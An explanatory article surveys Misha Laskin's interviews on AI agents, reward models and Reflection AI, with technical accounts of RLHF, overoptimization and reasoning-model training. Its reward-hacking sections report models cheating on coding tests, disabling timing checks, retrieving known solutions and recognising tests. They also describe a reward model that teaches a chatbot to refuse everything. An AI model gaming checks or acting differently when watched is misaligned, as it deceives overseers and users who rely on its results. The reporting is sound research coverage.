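# Misha Laskin's interviews on AI agents, reward models and American open-weight AI, 2024 to 2026

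## Laskin's route from DeepMind to Reflection AI, and where he has told it

Misha Laskin is an AI researcher and the chief executive of Reflection AI, an American company that develops language models and agents. Before co-founding Reflection in March 2024, he worked at Google DeepMind, where he led the training of reward models for Gemini, Google's family of language models. A reward model scores another model's answers during that model's training.

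Few people who have held that job discuss it in public at length. Steve Hsu, a physicist who interviewed Laskin for the podcast Manifold, said he always has to guess what Google or OpenAI is doing in training. Laskin's interviews provide some of that information. He also gives them as a founder who needs money, staff and customers, and two of the podcasts came from people whose firms had invested in his company.

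### AlphaGo and the basic concepts

AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in Seoul in 2016. Laskin often refers to it, and most of his terms are easiest to explain using it as an example.

Laskin defined an agent in *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, a July 2024 episode of Training Data, the podcast of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He said an agent is an AI system that reasons on its own and takes as many steps as it needs in an environment to reach a goal it has been given. AlphaGo is an agent by this definition. Its environment is the board, its steps are moves, and its goal is to win.

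DeepMind trained AlphaGo in two phases. In the first, imitation learning, a neural network learned to predict the next move from the games of strong human players, which made it a fairly good player. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), the network played games, got feedback on whether it had won, and became more likely to repeat the kind of play that led to wins. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile of Reflection's founders on Sequoia's website, Kosner writes that the policy network proposed moves, a second network estimated how good a position was, and a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search simulated possible continuations.

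The second phase can go past what humans know. In game two, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a blunder to Lee and to much of the audience; Kosner gives the odds of a human playing it as 1 in 10,000. Laskin says that about ten moves later it turned out to have put AlphaGo in a winning position. He concluded that the program was doing more than brute-force calculation. DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the human games, started from random play and ended up stronger. Laskin doesn't expect that to carry over to most problems. He told Sequoia Capital that Go is a special case because a game ends fairly quickly and then you know who won. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar relied heavily on imitation, and no "Zero" version of it followed.

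Language models go through the same two phases. Pre-training is the imitation phase, with text from the internet in place of Go games. Everything after it is post-training, and that includes reinforcement learning. The trouble is what to use as the score. AlphaGo had a ground-truth reward, a score that cannot be wrong about success, because a finished game has a winner. Nobody has such a score for whether a chatbot's answer was a good one. The usual substitute is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works like this:

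1. People rank several outputs of the model.
2. A reward model, itself a language model, learns to predict those rankings.
3. The policy trains against the reward model's predictions, which stand in for the missing ground truth.

A policy can also learn to score well by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

Laskin also distinguishes between breadth, which is how many kinds of task a system can attempt, and depth, which is how complex a task it can finish reliably. AlphaGo has only depth (it can't play tic-tac-toe), while the chatbots of 2024 had mostly breadth. He calls a system with both a universal agent, or "digital AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

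### From physics to Gemini

Laskin's family left Russia for Israel when he was one and moved to Washington state when he was nine. They settled in the Tri-Cities, a desert area that grew up around the Manhattan Project's plutonium works at Hanford. He had few friends there and a lot of time, and he found Richard Feynman's physics lectures on his parents' shelves. He studied physics and literature at Yale, then took a doctorate in theoretical physics at the University of Chicago. By the end he was impatient. He said on Manifold that he had become an expert in a very narrow area of science and might wait decades to learn whether the work mattered. He told Sequoia Capital that he wanted to find the "root node", or fundamental, problem of his own time, as physics had been a hundred years earlier.

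He then taught himself to code, went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and after a "random walk" through ideas ended up with a company that predicted how much stock retailers should order. It earned revenue but was closer to a consultancy than a product business, and he didn't much care about the retailers' problem. He is self-critical about this in both interviews and presents it as a lesson about picking work that still interests you when it goes badly.

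He saw AlphaGo while running this company. Kosner gives a tidier account, in which a newly graduated physicist reads the AlphaGo paper and abruptly changes course. Kosner also describes the startup as an AI company, but Laskin has said it had nothing to do with AI.

He dropped it and taught himself deep learning. OpenAI had published a list of research problems it wanted outsiders to try, and around 2018 or 2019 Laskin picked one and sent OpenAI's researchers questions, mostly by cold email. One of the researchers introduced him to Pieter Abbeel, whose laboratory at Berkeley works on robotics and reinforcement learning. Laskin was also in the selection process for a fellowship at OpenAI. He chose Berkeley because he thought a postdoc would let him try more ideas in less time, and because it wasn't obvious then that AI would matter commercially.

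He spent about two and a half years there. *Decision Transformer*, his most cited paper from the period, treated reinforcement learning as sequence prediction, using the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In 2021 he interviewed with Volodymyr Mnih, who was first author on the DQN paper. DQN, a system that played Atari games, started the deep reinforcement learning era in 2013. Mnih was setting up a "general agents" team for DeepMind in Toronto, and Laskin joined it. The two trained a transformer to mimic a reinforcement learning algorithm. To their surprise, Mnih told Kosner, it learned a much more efficient algorithm than the one it was copying.

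The team's main problem was generality. Reinforcement learning had produced superhuman players of single games, but each new domain meant retraining the whole system, and for most tasks people care about, nobody could collect enough data to do that. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Laskin was in New Orleans for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and had a talk to give that afternoon. He told Manifold that he had "some kind of dissociative moment" and wondered why he was saying these words when something else so clearly mattered more. He had tried the chatbot that day. It was weak and couldn't act on its own, but he could ask it about almost anything, and he saw in it the generality he had been trying to achieve with a different method. Once home, he dropped his research and joined a small group that became the reinforcement learning and RLHF team for Gemini.

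Accounts of his role there differ. The notes to The MAD Podcast's *Ex‑DeepMind Researcher Misha Laskin on Enterprise Super‑Intelligence* (2025) describe him as "leading RLHF for Google Gemini". Laskin himself told Sequoia Capital that Ioannis Antonoglou led the RLHF effort and that he led a key part of it, reward model training. Kosner likewise reports that Antonoglou, one of the main engineers of AlphaGo and later Laskin's co-founder, took charge of RLHF and asked Laskin to lead on reward models. Laskin's account is more credible because he gives himself the smaller role despite having every incentive to claim the bigger one. His role also gives him somewhat more authority on how to score a model's output than on the rest of the training.

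### Why he left

Laskin left DeepMind after the launch of Gemini 1.5 in early 2024. By then he had worked on language models for little more than a year. Kosner writes that he spent two years on Gemini, which doesn't fit the dates.

The work had convinced him that nothing in the recipe for chatbots was specific to chat. The model got good at chat because the team collected data on chat, he told Sequoia Capital, and collecting data for another capability would unlock that too. He granted that it wasn't quite so simple, because chat is a matter of taste while a task is either done or not, and they call for different algorithms. But the model designs worked and the training methods were fairly stable. More computing power had also solved some problems that he had expected to need a research breakthrough, such as getting models to handle very long inputs. He thought the missing pieces were data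 for tasks other than chat, some way for the model to plan and search ahead, and a scalable way to verify that it had done the task correctly.

Laskin said he could have pursued this at DeepMind, but he left to move faster. He said the large laboratories were focused on breadth, and he described their groups working on depth as being on "side quests". He wanted a company that worked only on depth. He also thought time was short, because he expected something resembling digital AGI in about three years.

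Laskin gave this account to his own investors a few months after founding the company. His technical bet has held up well. Reinforcement learning on top of language models was not the obvious direction in March 2024, and every major laboratory now does it. His claim about speed is harder to believe. Google began work on reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to think at length before they answer, while Laskin was still there. He told Manifold that he wasn't on that team but had colleagues who were. Reflection did not release its first model, Beam, until October 2026, according to *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

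Laskin and Antonoglou founded Reflection AI in March 2024. Most new AI companies at the time were building products on closed models and had no control over how those models behaved. Reflection did its own training, running reinforcement learning on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It operated out of public view for a year. On 7 March 2025 it announced $130 million in funding and the goal of reaching superintelligence through autonomous coding agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-DeepMind Researchers’ New Startup Aims for Superintelligence* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Superintelligence startup Reflection AI launches with $130M in funding* (2025) put its valuation at $555 million.

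### The interviews

Sequoia co-led Reflection's first funding round, and Stephanie Zhan, who interviewed Laskin with Sonya Huang in 2024, is one of its partners on the investment. Kosner is Sequoia's editorial director, so his profile also comes from an investor. Sarah Guo, the host of No Priors' *Asimov* (2025), founded the venture firm Conviction, which both Sacra and Startup Intros (2025) list among Reflection's backers in March 2025. Neither list includes FirstMark, the firm of MAD Podcast host Matt Turck, or any of the other hosts.

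Independent interviewers didn't necessarily ask hard questions, though. In his introduction to Core Memory's *The Open Source AI Model For The West* (2025), the journalist Ashlee Vance admitted that he had not been paying enough attention to open models.

Two of the episodes, Training Data and Manifold, have full public transcripts, which are the best evidence for what Laskin thinks about training. Manifold released its episode, *Misha Laskin, Reflection.ai* (2025), on 13 March 2025, six days after the funding announcement. Two other episodes have third-party summaries, which are reliable enough for the topics discussed but not for his wording: Summify's *Solve coding, solve AGI*, on his appearance on the podcast Latent Space, and TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI raises $2B to build the 'American DeepSeek'* (2025), on the technology talk show TBPN. Reflection AI's press page lists the CNBC appearance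 of April 2026, in which Laskin confirmed a funding round that valued the company at $25 billion before the new money, about 45 times its valuation thirteen months earlier.

| Date | Outlet and host | Host an investor? | What Reflection was selling | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Training Data, Stephanie Zhan and Sonya Huang; full transcript from Sequoia Capital | Yes, Sequoia | No product yet; it was hiring researchers and engineers | Why agents lacked depth, and why rewards are hard |
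| March 2025 | Latent Space | Not listed | Autonomous coding agents | Coding as the route to AGI |
| 13 March 2025 | Manifold, Steve Hsu; full transcript | Not listed | Autonomous coding agents | From physics to AI; reinforcement learning on language models |
| 17 July 2025 | No Priors, Sarah Guo | Yes, Conviction | Asimov, an agent that answers questions about a company's code | Designing agents around customers' needs |
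| 17 July 2025 | The MAD Podcast, Matt Turck | Not listed | Asimov | Superintelligence for a single organisation |
| 10 October 2025 | TBPN | Not listed | Planned open-weight models, with paid services on top | An American answer to the Chinese company DeepSeek |
| 19 November 2025 | Core Memory, Ashlee Vance | Not listed | Planned open-weight models | Why the West needs open models |
| 23 April 2026 | CNBC's Squawk Box | Not listed | Open-weight models, still unreleased | The new funding round |

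Laskin also appeared on TBPN in July 2025 and on CNBC that October, and London Tech Week's page *Misha Laskin* lists him as a speaker. When Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026, the company's chief technology officer, not Laskin, explained the model's training in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026).

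## The 2024 interview: why agents were unreliable and why rewards were the hard part

When Laskin appeared on Training Data in July 2024, coding agents failed at most tasks. Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, put their success rate at 13 or 14% on SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses tests to check whether an agent has fixed a real GitHub issue in a code repository. According to Sequoia Capital's episode summary, the best agents scored in the high teens. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that people have confirmed to be solvable, and 80% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, according to Digital Applied (2026). The scores aren't strictly comparable because the sets of issues differ, but that can't account for most of the gap.

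Laskin blamed agents' failures in 2024 on a lack of depth. Chatbots had breadth, he said, because the internet is in effect a huge collection of different tasks, such as describing historical events on Wikipedia and answering questions about code on Stack Overflow. But it has little data on how to think through a long task step by step. Labs were training on math and code in the hope that the skill would carry over, which Laskin thought was "not really addressing the problem head on". His co-founder Antonoglou, in his own interview with Sequoia Capital, called agents' inconsistency the "sometimes" problem.

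The diagnosis suited Laskin, a founder whose company worked on depth, but most of it can be checked with arithmetic and published experiments.

### Error accumulation

An agent has some chance of going wrong at every step, and the chances compound. Laskin gave no figures, but if each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and one that gets 99% right finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. To finish 90% of 100-step tasks, an agent would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

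This assumes that the agent never repairs an error. Programmers often see a test fail and fix the code, and an agent can do that too. If it repairs a fraction r of its errors, its effective success rate per step is p + (1 − p)r. With p at 95% and r at 80%, that rate is 99%, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%.

Laskin said compounding makes it "basically impossible" to be reliable on a meaningful task. That was too strong for agents that can check their own work. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person about 11 hours. That is still far from reliable, and unnoticed errors remain a problem because later work builds on them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) is a benchmark that tests this by having an agent make a series of changes to the same codebase, starting each time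 from the code it left behind. Most of the checks cover the agent's earlier work as well as the new step.

### The recipe for agents

Most agents in 2024 were chatbots with elaborate prompts. Laskin found it "almost a miracle" that this worked, since nobody had trained the models to act. He saw a prompted agent as a good starting point for reinforcement learning, which needs some successes to reinforce. Researchers call a lack of successes the sparse reward problem. At 13%, an agent succeeds about once in eight attempts, which is enough to begin training.

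The rest of his recipe was a supply of tasks, usually from products people use; an environment with the tools the agent needs, such as a code editor; and scalable verification, which he thought was perhaps the biggest challenge.

This is close to how companies now train coding agents. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, describes a pipeline that builds a task, an environment and a verifier from a single GitHub pull request (a proposed code change) that fixed a known issue. The pipeline separates the fix from its tests, restores the code to its earlier state and puts it in a container where an agent can work. It keeps the tests as a verifier only if they fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, also identifies verification as the hard part, as Laskin did, and finds that it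 often limits this kind of training more than the model's capability does.

One of Laskin's forecasts has done less well so far. He said people will always need a prompt to state the goal, but prompts that do the agent's thinking for it and keep it "on rails" will disappear. He was applying an essay he is fond of, "the bitter lesson" by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton argued that systems built on their designers' own rules of thumb lose to systems that can use more computing power, either through learning or through search, which means working out many possible plans and picking the best. Laskin also thought that language models needed search, which DeepSeek-R1 soon put in doubt. On a later episode of Sequoia Capital's *Training Data*, Logan Kilpatrick of Google, which sells models, said startups were still racing to build harnesses, the software that supplies a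 model with tools and instructions. He made a similar forecast, that models would absorb that work in about 12 months.

### Reward models and the chatbot that never answers

Laskin told Sequoia Capital that with a ground-truth reward "you're kind of guaranteed success", and cited AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI's Dota player as examples. His own point about sparse rewards shows this is an exaggeration, because an agent can't learn from even a perfectly accurate reward if it never receives it.

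Where no such score exists, a reward model gives each answer a number. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person shown answers i and j prefers i with probability

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. The reward model can pick up on anything that separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, including things the developers never thought about.

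Laskin's example was a chatbot that learns to refuse everything:

1. The developers don't want it to discuss certain sensitive topics, so they add examples in which the preferred answer is an apology and a refusal.
2. They forget to add examples in which a sensitive question gets a proper answer.
3. The reward model learns that refusing is good in general.
4. During training, the policy sometimes refuses harmless questions too, and scores well.
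5. Reinforcement learning makes refusals more common until the chatbot answers nothing.

He suspected that something like this was behind users' complaints that chatbots had stopped answering questions, but he gave no data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a later case, in which the company's models kept mentioning goblins. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training data. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company had to add an instruction to that model's prompt.

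A bad judge also spoils planning. Laskin compared it to chess, where thinking ten moves ahead is pointless if you misjudge every position. More searching can even make the result worse, because a search returns the plan with the highest score, and the more plans it compares, the more likely it is to return one the judge has badly overrated.

### The paper he called underrated

Laskin recommended a paper on this, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which he said described the fundamental problem of post-training. The three OpenAI researchers wanted to measure how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth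 for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Best-of-n is a simple form of search, so it tests Laskin's chess argument fairly directly. To measure how far the optimized policy had moved from the original, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as its square root, these curves fitted the average gold score:

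- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α determines the early gain and β the later damage. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watched only that score would see nothing wrong. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found the formula still held.

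They give one question as an illustration: "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Number of answers written | Answer the proxy picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between 10 and 100 answers, the proxy score nearly quadruples while the gold score drops below zero. Results for a single question are noisier than the average, and the gold score for this one later recovers. The gold model rates a pothole above a sponge, so its scores aren't perfect either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

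Laskin said the effect "happens at all scales" and for every algorithm in the paper. That is accurate, but the paper tested only two optimization methods and two sizes of policy, and the damage varied considerably. Larger proxies and more training comparisons both gave better gold scores. Laskin's explanation was that the policy gets smart enough to find holes in the reward model, but this doesn't fit well with the finding that the 6-billion-parameter policy did not overoptimize more than the one with 1.2 billion. In these experiments, selecting for high scores was enough to cause overoptimization. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

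Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K passes about log M, more optimization adds nothing and may do harm. More data raises the limit, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the best possible gain by about 41%. Laskin was right that the problem is general for scores learned from preferences, but such scores are still useful because developers can stop optimizing before the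 peak.

### Reward hacking in coding agents

Laskin thought in 2024 that rewards were hard to get right even for code, which a computer can test, because code can pass its unit tests and still be wrong. Evidence since then strongly supports him.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned it, and disabled the timing check. On one research task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. Across a broader set of tasks the rate was only 0.7%, perhaps because o3 couldn't see the scoring code there. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the chip task was what the user intended, it answered "no" every time. Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference.

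*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that makes cheating easy, suggests that writing more tests, the obvious remedy, doesn't help much. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated outright on it. Hidden tests were only minimally better at catching this, while a language model that read the code caught the clear cases well.

The Qwen Team saw cheating during training. In about 4% of one model's attempts, the agent searched for an existing solution, and 72% of those attempts passed, against 60% overall. Reinforcement learning makes whatever passes more common, so this behaviour would grow if nobody stopped it. Qwen filtered out tasks with misleading tests and monitored what the agents did. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%, though any hacks the monitor missed would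 not be counted as hacking. Qwen concluded that no fixed reward keeps working as the policy improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier.

By 2026, cheating was also making it hard to measure how capable agents were. METR's 11-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol counts cheating as failure. If cheating is counted as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, and METR doesn't consider either figure robust. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the coding company Cursor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successes had retrieved a known solution. High benchmark scores from 2026 should therefore be discounted somewhat.

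More capable models don't always cheat more. Rogero cites studies on both sides, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

### "Safety is reliability"

Late in the interview, Laskin said that, to him, "safety is reliability". In his view, an agent that breaks things on your computer is unsafe, and you want it to do what you intended and asked. He acknowledged that this was maybe a "utilitarian" sort of safety.

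There is a good case for this view. Much of the harm an agent can do on a computer comes from actions its user never intended, such as deleting files or faking a test result. Laskin's definition includes the user's intention, so an agent that cheats is unreliable no matter how well it scores. So better rewards would make agents both more useful and safer. Anthropic has found evidence of such a link. Rogero reports that a model that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research.

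But developers can't measure reliability in this sense. They measure how often an agent passes a check, and an agent can pass reliably while pursuing the wrong goal. On METR's research task, for example, o3 always ended up cheating.

An agent might also behave well only when someone is checking. To do that, it must be able to tell a test from real use, and current models often can. Snorkel AI (2026) found signs that Claude Fable 5 recognised that a coding benchmark was a test in 49% of trials, up from 16.7% for Opus 4.8. When it did, it tended to search for leaked solutions, so recognising the test did not make it behave better. Such recognition still makes test results a weaker guide to what a model does elsewhere, and OpenAI lists it as a limitation of its alignment tests on Astra.

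For Laskin, less misbehaviour would mean a safer system. METR, however, would worry that a later model that cheated much less than GPT-5.6 Sol had learned to evade detection. It found Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because it was so overt and because OpenAI had caught and reported similar incidents. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the testing group Apollo Research found Sol far less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested. Sol may have noticed the tests less often, or it may have noticed them without saying so.

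Safety and reliability can also conflict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the public version has safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. According to Digital Applied, Fable 5's safeguards interrupted 20.9% of its runs on one coding benchmark and handed the work to a weaker model. A legitimate user would call that unreliable. Without the safeguards, the model would be more reliable for everyone, including people who want to do harm, whom Laskin's formula doesn't account for.

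Laskin offered part of an answer to the problem of hidden goals. Just before he equated safety with reliability, he praised Anthropic's work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, the paper identified in Sequoia Capital's show notes, describes how Claude represents millions of concepts. Laskin thought such work was starting to be useful for finding "lying neurons" that developers could suppress. A method that exposed a model's goals directly would deal with the problem because it wouldn't depend on how the model behaves in tests. But two years later, METR based its reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol on monitoring and on OpenAI not training against the model's written reasoning, rather than on interpretability.

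### The three-year forecast

Laskin's forecast of something that "resembles" digital AGI in "three or so years" falls due around mid-2027.

He gave two reasons for his forecast. Experts had thought strong computer Go was decades away, and then DeepMind solved it within months. Language models are also so slow and expensive to train that researchers can't have run many experiments yet, so he expected plenty of room for improvement. But the expense could just as well be a reason to expect slow progress. He named no test that would settle whether the forecast had come true, and "resembles" is vague enough to fit many outcomes.

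Progress on coding has been fast enough to make the three-year forecast look less rash than it did. Broader results in mid-2026 were weaker. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 24% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for agents, and Claude Fable 5 passed 22%, with safeguards slightly lowering Fable's figure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since then, and the forecast has a little over six months left.

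## The 2025 interviews: reinforcement learning, coding and superintelligence for one company

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, two months after Laskin's first long interview. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, two months before his next ones. Both are reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI kept most of its method secret, but DeepSeek published a paper, so R1 is the better test of what Laskin had said in 2024.

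### What R1 confirmed

The RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives adding up the primes below 20 as an example of a checkable problem. The model reasons and writes a final answer, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is 77. For coding problems, the program runs the code.

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero this way, with no human-written reasoning to copy, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

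A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one has an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek trained the full R1 by alternating between imitation of selected examples and reinforcement learning, and used a reward model for human preferences only in the last stage.

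Much of this supports Laskin's diagnosis. Training for depth worked once there was a reliable way to verify answers. DeepSeek kept reward models out of the main reasoning stage because a policy can hack them. On that risk, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites a paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that Laskin had called underrated.

He was less accurate about the large labs, whose work on depth he had called "side quests". OpenAI must already have been working on o1 when he said this. In March 2025 he told Manifold that reasoning had been one of many things the labs were pursuing, and that it hadn't been clear beforehand how powerful it would be.

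DeepSeek's results also counted against his expectation that models would need search. The company tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used. It had the model mark its reasoning steps, searched for answers using a value model (which estimates how promising a partial answer is), and trained both models on the results. But text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game, and when DeepSeek limited the search, the search got stuck on mediocre answers. The value model was also hard to train, and a search is only as good as the evaluations that guide it, as Laskin had argued using chess.

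Search may still turn out to be useful, though the evidence from *DeepSearch* (2025) is limited to a very small model. *DeepSearch* built tree search into the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, a record for that size, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours.

### Whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new

Hsu suggested to Laskin that reinforcement learning doesn't make the pre-trained model stronger and only gets it to behave more usefully. Laskin agreed about breadth, because nobody can easily recreate the diversity of the internet, but disagreed about depth. He said a model sometimes finds a working strategy by accident, and training reinforces it so that the model learns to use it.

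This depends on the model solving the problem by chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

Researchers can test the disagreement by comparing pass@1, how often a single attempt succeeds, with pass@K, how often at least one of K attempts does. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, it should raise pass@1, but the original model should catch up as K grows. The question is still open. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that recent studies have raised doubts about whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can do, and they propose a modified method that they say does. If they are right that a special method is needed, Laskin was too confident about ordinary reinforcement learning.

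Hsu also pointed out that R1's accuracy curve on AIME, a mathematics competition, seemed to flatten late in training. Laskin answered that reinforcement learning curves tend to be log-linear as long as verification is good and the model tries reasonable strategies. In symbols, after N steps of training,

score ≈ a + b log₁₀ N

so every tenfold increase in training adds the same b points. On an ordinary axis such a curve looks as if it is levelling off. If b is 10, going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 adds 10 points, but the last 1,000 of those steps add less than half a point. So Hsu's graph doesn't refute Laskin.

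It doesn't support him much either, because a real plateau would look similar. Laskin conceded that algorithms do stop learning in practice, though he said there are usually ways around it. An accuracy score also can't exceed 100%, and on a log-linear curve each equal gain takes ten times the resources of the one before.

### From answers to actions

Laskin called R1 "a fairly weak form of RL". The model reasons at length, gives one answer and gets one score, which he described as single-step reinforcement learning. An agent on a computer reasons, acts, observes the effect and reasons again, perhaps dozens of times. Training it well means working out which of its actions helped or hurt the final result, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

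Suppose an agent takes 50 actions and fails because the 12th deleted a file it needed. A single score at the end counts equally against all 50, including the other 49, which may have been fine. Over many runs the deletion will stand out, because runs without it succeed more often, but long tasks require a lot of runs for this to happen.

Scoring each step would be more efficient. DeepSeek had tried that too but gave it up, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, summarises the reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and using a model to judge the steps invites reward hacking. Laskin's next stage for the field therefore involved a problem that DeepSeek had failed to solve, and he didn't offer a solution on Manifold. Coding is an easier case because an agent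 can run tests partway through.

He also said that reinforcement learning "couples" a model to the environment it trains in. A model that trains with a particular code editor and browser will master them, but it loses generality and may do worse with other tools. His examples were AlphaGo, tied to the Go board, and AlphaStar, tied to StarCraft. He guessed that OpenAI had made its Deep Research product by training o3 further on the product's own browsing tools, though he said he didn't know. He said general enough training might carry over to new tools.

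If Laskin is right, whoever builds the product should also train the model. That was Reflection's pitch to investors, so he had a reason to believe it.

Laskin thought people overlooked task data as a bottleneck. Reasoning models had worked because mathematics and textbook coding come with large, varied collections of questions and answers. Nobody had a comparable collection of browser tasks with rewards attached. He noted that DeepSeek's paper, though otherwise very open, contained almost no information about its data.

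Laskin gave the same explanation when Hsu complained that models don't take correction the way a graduate student does. He asked how often a model's training data had included a correction and a good response to it. He suspected that R1's habit of writing "wait" and backtracking came partly from examples that DeepSeek had deliberately put into the data.

### The thesis test and the two-year forecast

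Laskin had tried to get a reasoning model to reproduce his doctoral thesis. The thesis concerned the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which electrons confined to a thin layer in a strong magnetic field behave collectively as if they carried fractions of a charge. In it, he expanded the electron density as a series. He said the first term is basically undergraduate physics, the second belongs in a graduate course, and the third contains a geometric constant that he discovered. However he prompted the model, it got the first two terms but not the third.

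Laskin tried only one problem, and informally. The test was also fairly generous, since he had already worked out the result and could pose the question in the right way. He took the failure as a sign that language models had not produced their move 37, a discovery outside what people already knew.

Laskin still expected superintelligence soon. Deep reinforcement learning had taken at least five years to get from DQN in 2013 to AlphaGo Zero and its successors, and he thought the same development would take "a couple of years" for language models, with far more money and better infrastructure. He expected a language model to be superintelligent in some meaningful areas of knowledge work by then, with physics and mathematics perhaps changing first. That would be around March 2027, slightly before the date he forecast in 2024 for something like digital AGI.

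Mathematics was a natural choice because a computer can check a proof. By his own theory, that should make it one of the first fields where AI succeeds. For the same reason, success in mathematics is weak evidence that AI will succeed at work that is harder to check.

He didn't say which areas of knowledge work would count as meaningful, so the forecast could come true in mathematics alone. A company would then learn little from it about the rest of its work.

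### Why coding

Reflection responded to the shortage of data and checks by starting with code. According to Summify's machine-written summary of his March 2025 appearance on Latent Space, Laskin argued that code is a natural interface for language models because they learned from text. He said a mouse and screen suit people because they evolved to move around and point at things, but teaching a model to use a mouse would take a great deal of noisy data.

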